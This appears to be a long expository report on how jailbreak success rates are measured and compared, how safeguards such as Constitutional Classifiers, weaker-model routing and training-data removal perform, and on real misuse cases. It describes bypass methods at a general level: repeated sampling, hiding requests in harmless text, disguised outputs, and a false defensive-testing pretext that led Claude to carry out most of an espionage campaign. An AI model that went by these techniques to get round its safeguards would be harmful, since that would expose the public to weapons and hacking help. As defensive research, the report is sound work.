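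The speed of growth thus depends on the mix of requests as well as the model. Adding very hard requests to the set will flatten the curve for the same model.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to forecast large budgets from small tests. They assume that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its parameter α, which describes how the probabilities behave near zero, from n tries per request and then predict the rate for a larger budget N:

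ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 is about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Plugging in each request's observed rate instead gave an average error of 12.04 points. In one case against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, their forecast was 89.4%, and the plug-in forecast was 77.2%. The plug-in method did not overestimate the rate in any of the 12 combinations, as expected given the problem with zeros.

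The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

These forecasts assume that tries are independent and that the beta curve remains accurate for probabilities too small to observe. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed power law, reporting that in small open models the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. A forecast from 100 tries to a million is therefore much less certain than one from 100 to 1,000, which has reasonable support.

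Developers have a related problem, because a model that passes a small test may still behave harmfully when it answers billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a particular harmful behaviour and track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts predicted the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

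### What a zero rules out

A model that resists every attack in a test may still have a success rate above zero. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent tries and all of them fail. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which 300 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If an attack never succeeds in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

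A model that resists all 300 attacks in a test may still usually fail against a persistent attacker. The true attack success rate could be 1%, and at that rate someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials must also be independent, and they often aren't. If a tester makes ten tries at each of 30 requests, tries at the same request will tend to have the same result. If they always did, the test would contain only 30 independent observations and the limit would rise to about 9.5%.

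Sampling error matters for ordinary rates too. With 50 requests, a common number in academic tests, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Two attacks that score 45% and 55% on separate sets of that size could easily be equally effective.

These calculations don't cover an attacker who adapts. A confidence limit applies only to repeats of the same kind of attack, and an attacker who learns from each refusal changes p along the way. For Franco's fixed templates on Fable 5, treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.06%. That interval doesn't predict the result of the search over several prompts, which succeeded on 5.02% of the same requests.

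### When two rates measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare the problem to a clinical trial. If researchers measured two-year survival under a new drug and three-year survival under the old one, a higher figure for the new drug wouldn't show that it was better. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates a probability that the tester has to define by specifying what counts as success, which population of requests the sample represents, and what the attacker can do. Two rates are comparable only if their definitions are compatible and the test measures both accurately.

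Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival method sampled only one. Over 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The new method may have been better, but this comparison couldn't show that.

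The 2023 paper attributed its success to changes in the settings that control how a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests, sampling 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 success rate rose as the output became more random.

The earlier arithmetic explains how this can happen. More randomness made many requests slightly less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. The average barely changed, but over 49 tries those small chances added up.

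Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much more often a sophisticated attack succeeds than repeating the plain request. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, without using any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

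Their judge wasn't identical to the one in the earlier comparison, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% also doesn't measure danger, because many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves point out. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. When they checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. The result still undermines the ranking of attacks, because the attacks had received credit for the same easy requests.

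Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful. When they made each request once, none of their three judges accepted any of Llama 2 7B's answers. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, at the default settings of a popular program for running open models, the model gave at least one specific and convincing answer to 50% of the requests, according to their strictest judge. An informal check by hand gave a figure of about 42%. The refusal-phrase check gave 100%, partly because a judge's errors also accumulate over many tries.

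They also showed that changing the number of responses allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack based on layered fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while an attack that rewrote the prompt succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both were allowed at most five, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

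The choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain gaps this large. However, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so they can't attribute the reversal to the number of responses alone. They ran each version once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They tested three small open models, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems, although unequal budgets are a problem for models of any size.

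### One setting or many

Most automated attacks have settings, such as the style of persuasion or the number of rounds. Researchers often try several and report the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that a report should give results for every setting tested.

They propose two additional measures. Variant sensitivity is (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR, which is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

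One study tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. In one, an attacker model rewrote prompts using three styles of persuasion and up to three rounds, for nine settings. The other encoded the requests to disguise them and had 36 settings.

| Attack and target | Best setting | Average setting | Union coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
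| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The results for Llama support the proposal most strongly. A developer who saw only the 17% would not know that 43 of the 100 requests had succeeded under at least one setting.

The sensitivity measure has a serious weakness: its value depends on which settings the researchers include. In the encoding attack on Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never worked. Leaving them out would lower the measure from 0.84 to 0.52 without changing what any attacker could do. The measure is meaningful only alongside a full list of the settings, and readers can't compare values from two papers with different lists.

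Union coverage has a different problem, since trying more settings also means making more attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal interpret the higher coverage as evidence that different settings succeed on different requests. On Mistral-7B, the three persuasion styles had individual success rates of 53%, 55% and 69% after three rounds. If they had succeeded independently of each other, together they would have covered about 93% of requests, more than the 88% observed. The extra attempts could therefore account for the increase, even if no style works better on particular requests. A fairer test would compare the coverage of three different styles with that of the best style run three times, but they report no such comparison.

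### Is the worst case all a defender needs?

One reply to these critiques is that real attackers use whatever works best, so anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe should look at the highest success rate and ignore the rest. On this view, an average of 16% across settings does little to reassure a defender if one setting succeeds 81% of the time.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call this the strongest counterargument to their proposal, and they don't want researchers to stop reporting the best setting. They answer that an attacker can try one setting, fail, and move on to another, so the best single setting isn't the worst case and union coverage is closer to what the defender faces. This is a good answer even if the higher coverage comes only from additional tries, because a real attacker can make those too. But it does little to defend the average, which describes an attacker who chooses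 settings blindly.

A worst-case attack success rate (ASR) also needs a limit on the attacker's resources. If every request has some chance of success, however small, the ASR approaches 100% as the number of tries increases. A tester might set the limit in tries, money, computing time or hours of an expert's work.

The highest attack success rate found in a test is a lower bound on what attackers can do, so a low maximum may mean that the model is strong or that the testers were weak. If companies published only their maximum, the one that tested hardest would tend to look the least safe, which would discourage thorough testing.

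One reproducible success can be enough for a developer deciding whether a particular weakness needs fixing, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming from their criticism. But if someone compares two rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works, both rates have to come from equally capable attackers.

A defender may learn more from how much effort each success takes. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the ASR. If an attacker makes 20 tries per request on average and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes 50 tries on average. Dividing this by the figure for the same model without the defence shows how many times more effort an attacker needs because of the defence. The average can still mislead if the easy successes are all on requests that hardly matter.

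### What a report has to state

These three critiques make many of the same recommendations. Those recommendations and the points about sampling error suggest that a report needs to state the following before anyone can compare its ASR with another report's.

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Requests | How many there are, how the testers chose them, and which policy a harmful answer would break |
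| Success | The criterion, whether the rate counts requests or attempts, and the judge's error rates for each target and attack |
| Target | The model version, system prompt, generation settings and active safeguards |
| Attack | Every setting tested, the attacker's access, and whether the attack adapts to the target |
| Budget | Tries per request, stopping rules and the use of other models, with results at several budgets |
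| Baseline | The result of asking the plain requests the same number of times |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval that allows for related trials, and the variation between complete runs |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test included in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, attacks on the model succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, gives single-attempt rates of 0.2% and 0.5%. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

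The requests, attacks and budgets are therefore clear enough to support the main comparison, in which Opus 5 resisted these attacks better than Opus 4.8 at both budgets.

Having results for two attempt budgets also lets a reader check whether some cases are harder than others. If every attempt had the same 0.2% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives about 7.2%. Both observed rates are lower, which suggests that the successes are concentrated in certain scenarios or attacks. If so, growth beyond 15 attempts depends on the harder cases, and neither rate reliably predicts the success rate at 200 attempts. The Opus 4.6 card did include results for 200.

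The 1,130 attacks share 28 scenarios, so the success rate is more uncertain than it would be with 1,130 independent attacks. If a few scenarios account for most of the successes, a different 28 could produce a noticeably different rate. In a separate test of browser agents, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are independent and representative, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

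TechFeed describes the attacks as highly general, so the 2.0% mainly measures resistance to attacks that work widely. An attacker who spent a month studying Opus 5 specifically might do better.

Comparisons outside this benchmark are much weaker. The 33.6% that Opus 4.5 scored with only ten attempts came from an earlier test, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.0%. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced its previous Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had almost reached its limit. Rates from other companies' documents are also hard to compare. VentureBeat's comparison found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services, and that Google publishes no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. A customer choosing between these models would need someone to run the same attacks on all of them,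 with the same budget.

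## How well do current safeguards hold up?

A fair test of a safeguard needs an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

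One reply is that the researchers attacked each defence separately, whereas a commercial service combines several and can ban people who keep trying. Another is that few real attackers could match the researchers' skill and computing power. Both points are reasonable and justify testing a complete service against skilled attackers, but they don't make the original near-zero figures more informative.

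### Training the model to respond better

Ordinary refusal training was a weak defence against determined attackers in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of disguised questions about chemical weapons, and 86% of the attacks succeeded. They had first removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training.

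OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written policy before answering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks models in cooperation with their developers, lists it among the measures behind recent progress. Developers added other safeguards in the same period, so AISI's results don't show how much the reasoning contributed. The reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive, and users can still mislead the model by claiming a false but plausible purpose.

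A more capable model isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

OpenAI also trains its models to give the safe part of an answer when they can't give all of it. The model then has to judge whether an answer would do harm, which is often easier than judging whether the user is malicious. A nurse and a poisoner who ask the same question get the same reply, which still gives the nurse something useful.

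This makes over-refusal less harmful, but it requires finer judgements. In Franco's tests, for example, Fable 5.1's warnings about manipulative tactics looked like safe answers but still gave the attacker what they wanted. An attacker can also combine several partial answers.

Honest users may not realise that the model has held something back. Anthropic faced a related complaint in June 2026 for covertly limiting how much Fable 5 could help with AI research. It withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

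### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers built from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals.

A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category in the constitution. Other software translates, paraphrases and disguises them, and an attacker model adds new jailbreak attempts. Anthropic then trains one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

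After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the text if the estimate gets too high. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but an attacker may see the beginning of a harmful one.

The main aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most prohibited requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and a partial answer may sometimes be enough, so the actual protection could be much weaker.

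#### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack an early version of the safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively participated. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. It told participants how the system worked and which of their answers had passed, which is more than a real attacker would learn.

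Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, though nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports combined.

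Many of the best reports relied on exploiting the grading. Some participants rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the right points. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. The payments may also have discouraged people from looking for stronger attacks, because an answer needed only half the detail to earn one.

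Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many participants had heavily changed the questions to evade the classifiers.

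They then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of the disguised questions from 86% to less than 5% and used 23.7% more computing. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry. They tested this version against automated attacks using methods absent from its training, but the human red-teamers had attacked only its predecessor.

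In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. Four participants succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made such jailbreaks much harder to find but hadn't eliminated them.

#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Given this variation, the researchers expected that attackers could find versions that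 reduced accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. It resisted attacks better than the old pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. The researchers reduced the compute needed by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final design replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations the main model has already produced. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The probe shared fewer mistakes with the larger classifier than the small classifier had, so the combination caught attacks that either might have missed alone.

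Red-teamers now had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old input and output pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
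| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old pair increased the compute needed to run the model by close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system increases it by less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old pair had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of their other designs refused less than the final one.

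There is also only weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the one before it. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would be one or none nearly half the time. Even at the old pair's rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, which further weakens the comparison.

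Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. They didn't find one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

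### What does a false-positive rate of 0.1% cost?

If a service receives a million legitimate requests a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks 1,000 of them a day, or 365,000 a year. It would block 500 a day at a rate of 0.05%, 3,800 at 0.38%, and 440,000 at 44%.

Nearly all the blocks may be mistakes even if the classifier is very good. If it wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day and catches nine of the ten harmful ones, only nine of its 1,009 blocks are correct, which is less than 1%. A provider that banned everyone it blocked would mostly ban innocent people. Reviewing each block for two minutes would take about 34 hours of work every day.

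The mistakes also mainly affect particular users. If 10,000 of the million requests concern biology, chemistry or security and all 1,000 false positives are among them, one in ten of those requests gets blocked. Long tasks also give an AI agent more chances to be interrupted. If a task involves 200 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is about 18%.

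Whether this is worth it depends on what the classifier prevents. Suppose a looser threshold would cut false positives from 1,000 to 500 a day but let through one more harmful request a day. The stricter threshold is better only if answering that request would be more than 500 times as bad as a false block, which is almost certainly true for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude poem.

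### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A provider can also reduce the harm from each false positive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice when this happened. A user whose harmless question was flagged could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that only slightly weakens the classifier should unlock a harmless or borderline task before a dangerous one.

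Cybersecurity needs a wide margin because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests in this field into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
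| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Amazon researchers soon found a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June. Access returned on 1 July.

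Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it tested the claim on several models, including competitors'. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block whatever an attacker tries next.

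Routing a request to a weaker model protects only against tasks that model can't do. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8, the weaker model, was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, including on exploit development. If the weaker model can do the task, routing the request to it may help the attacker.

The false positives also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. By then Anthropic had begun to relax its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Axios reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity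 interventions per session.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

All these defences try to stop a model from using an ability it has. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring the ability, so that a jailbroken model can do less harm. This approach is especially attractive for open-weight models, because users can't switch it off as they can classifiers.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It had noticed that this ability grew as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

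Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal using its own test, which is based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code an attacker chooses. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

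Removing the data doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still exploit 81% of the flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, exploited 33.3%. The other improvements in K3.1 Pro therefore added much more hacking ability than the data removal took away.

The model remained very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. This skill probably explains why the removal did so little. Writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of software as fixing a bug, so a model can learn much of what it needs from ordinary code. Removal may work better for knowledge that is easier to separate, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. AISI describes early evidence that removal can prevent a model from learning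 harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise the method can be.

Removing training data also can't stop someone from supplying the missing material in the prompt or training the model further. Moonshot's comparison measures how much hacking the model can do when nothing blocks it, not how well it resists jailbreaks.

### Watching accounts and paying for bugs

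Account monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier for attackers, because the provider can notice them and ban the account. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final version of Constitutional Classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even a small fraction of those attempts from an ordinary account would give the provider many chances to notice. But the red-teamers had permission to attack, so their results don't show how much bans would have slowed them down.

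Monitoring is weaker against attackers who use several accounts or need only one answer. Its main drawback is reduced privacy, since a provider has to keep conversations to look for patterns in them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

Bug bounties give some of the people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, which had hosted its 2025 programme. 0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty programme, gives a rough idea of progress in *One jailbreak made headlines*. Of the jailbreaks in its catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 worked on Fable 5 before the suspension interrupted testing. These were existing techniques, so the fall shows that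 Fable 5 handles known attacks better but may overstate the improvement against new ones.

Providers also have to decide which reports matter. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, which Anthropic disputed was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since worked with several partners to draft a scale that rates severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

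How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what else is available. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have rated highly in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it also lets a provider call a jailbreak harmless because competitors' models are equally permissive.

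### How long does an expert need?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the time it needs to find one, rather than whether it succeeds, now distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones.

In 2024, AISI tested four models with simple attacks and got harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when it repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

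AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak that took an expert more than seven hours. That is roughly 40 times as long, although the comparison covers only one pair of systems. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

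In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The seven-hour result was for biology, which developers usually defend more heavily, so six hours isn't necessarily a step back. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Six hours looks like an improvement on ten minutes, but the models and requests were different.

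FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures effort in dollars. It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques in many ways, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), give these estimates:

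| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are estimates of what an attacker would need to spend with this toolkit. An expert who invents a new technique, as AISI's red team does, might spend less. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, so it treats its tests as a minimum standard, which a model can meet and still be insecure.

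#### Why more effort is still progress

If every system eventually breaks, increasing the time it takes from ten minutes to seven hours might seem to make no real difference. Seven hours is only a working day, and a well-funded group could easily spend that long on an attack.

Most potential attackers aren't well-funded experts. Anyone who can search the web can use a known jailbreak that works in ten minutes. If inventing a new one takes an expert seven hours, many people will fail or give up, and those who continue will produce more blocked requests for the provider to notice.

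The attacker may also have to find new jailbreaks repeatedly. If a provider finds and fixes each one after a day, an attacker who needs ten minutes to find another is barely slowed, but one who needs seven hours must spend most of every working day searching. This delay depends on the provider finding the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps it secret could use it for months, and one who shares it lets others use it with almost no effort. Automated attacks can also suddenly reduce the human effort required, so an estimate in expert hours may not stay accurate for long.

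AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time to prepare. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so others will eventually offer the same ability with weaker safeguards or none. Until then, in a period AISI calls an adaptation buffer, defenders can fix software, strengthen biosecurity and write rules.

#### Why the effort varies so much

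Developers can block misuse more easily in biology than in cybersecurity because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask the most dangerous biology questions. A strict biology classifier inconveniences some scientists, but an equally strict security classifier could obstruct a large share of ordinary programming. Many of the extra monitors cover only particular domains. Even within a domain, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

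Differences between providers' safeguards depend mostly on how much work each provider has put into building and testing them, and on which models it chooses to protect. The weaknesses FAR.AI found all belong to known classes of attack with existing defences, which some providers don't seem to have applied. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

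This unevenness limits what the best safeguards can achieve. Someone who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 instead, so Fable 5's classifiers make a difference only if Grok can't provide the same help. Strong safeguards therefore protect most on tasks where the best-defended models are also clearly the most capable.

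## What have people done with crafted prompts outside the laboratory?

Most prompts in documented cases of misuse are much simpler than those in research papers. People lie about their purpose or split a project into ordinary-looking tasks, and many also use stolen accounts.

### Resold access and abusive images

A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 abused commercial AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as CS0057.

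In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft describes how members of the network found customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into the customers' accounts. They altered what the AI services could do, then sold access along with detailed instructions for making prohibited content. The buyers often made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

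Microsoft says this took deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards. It kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to stop them from spreading. That protects the victims, but the public can't tell how much of the bypass came from the wording of the prompts and how much from the altered software. Banning the accounts would have helped little, because they belonged to paying customers.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft also took a GitHub code repository offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. In February 2025, it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, and the preliminary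 injunction doesn't establish that all of them are true.

The number of victims is unknown. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy service with more than 3,500 users, but suspected members were blaming each other by then, so the figure may be unreliable.

### A false purpose in an espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*), the attackers posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

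Real security firms make the same requests, so the text gave Claude little evidence that the story was false. The model's refusals didn't stop the campaign, and Anthropic's investigators had to find it and shut it down. By then, the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries, as Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.

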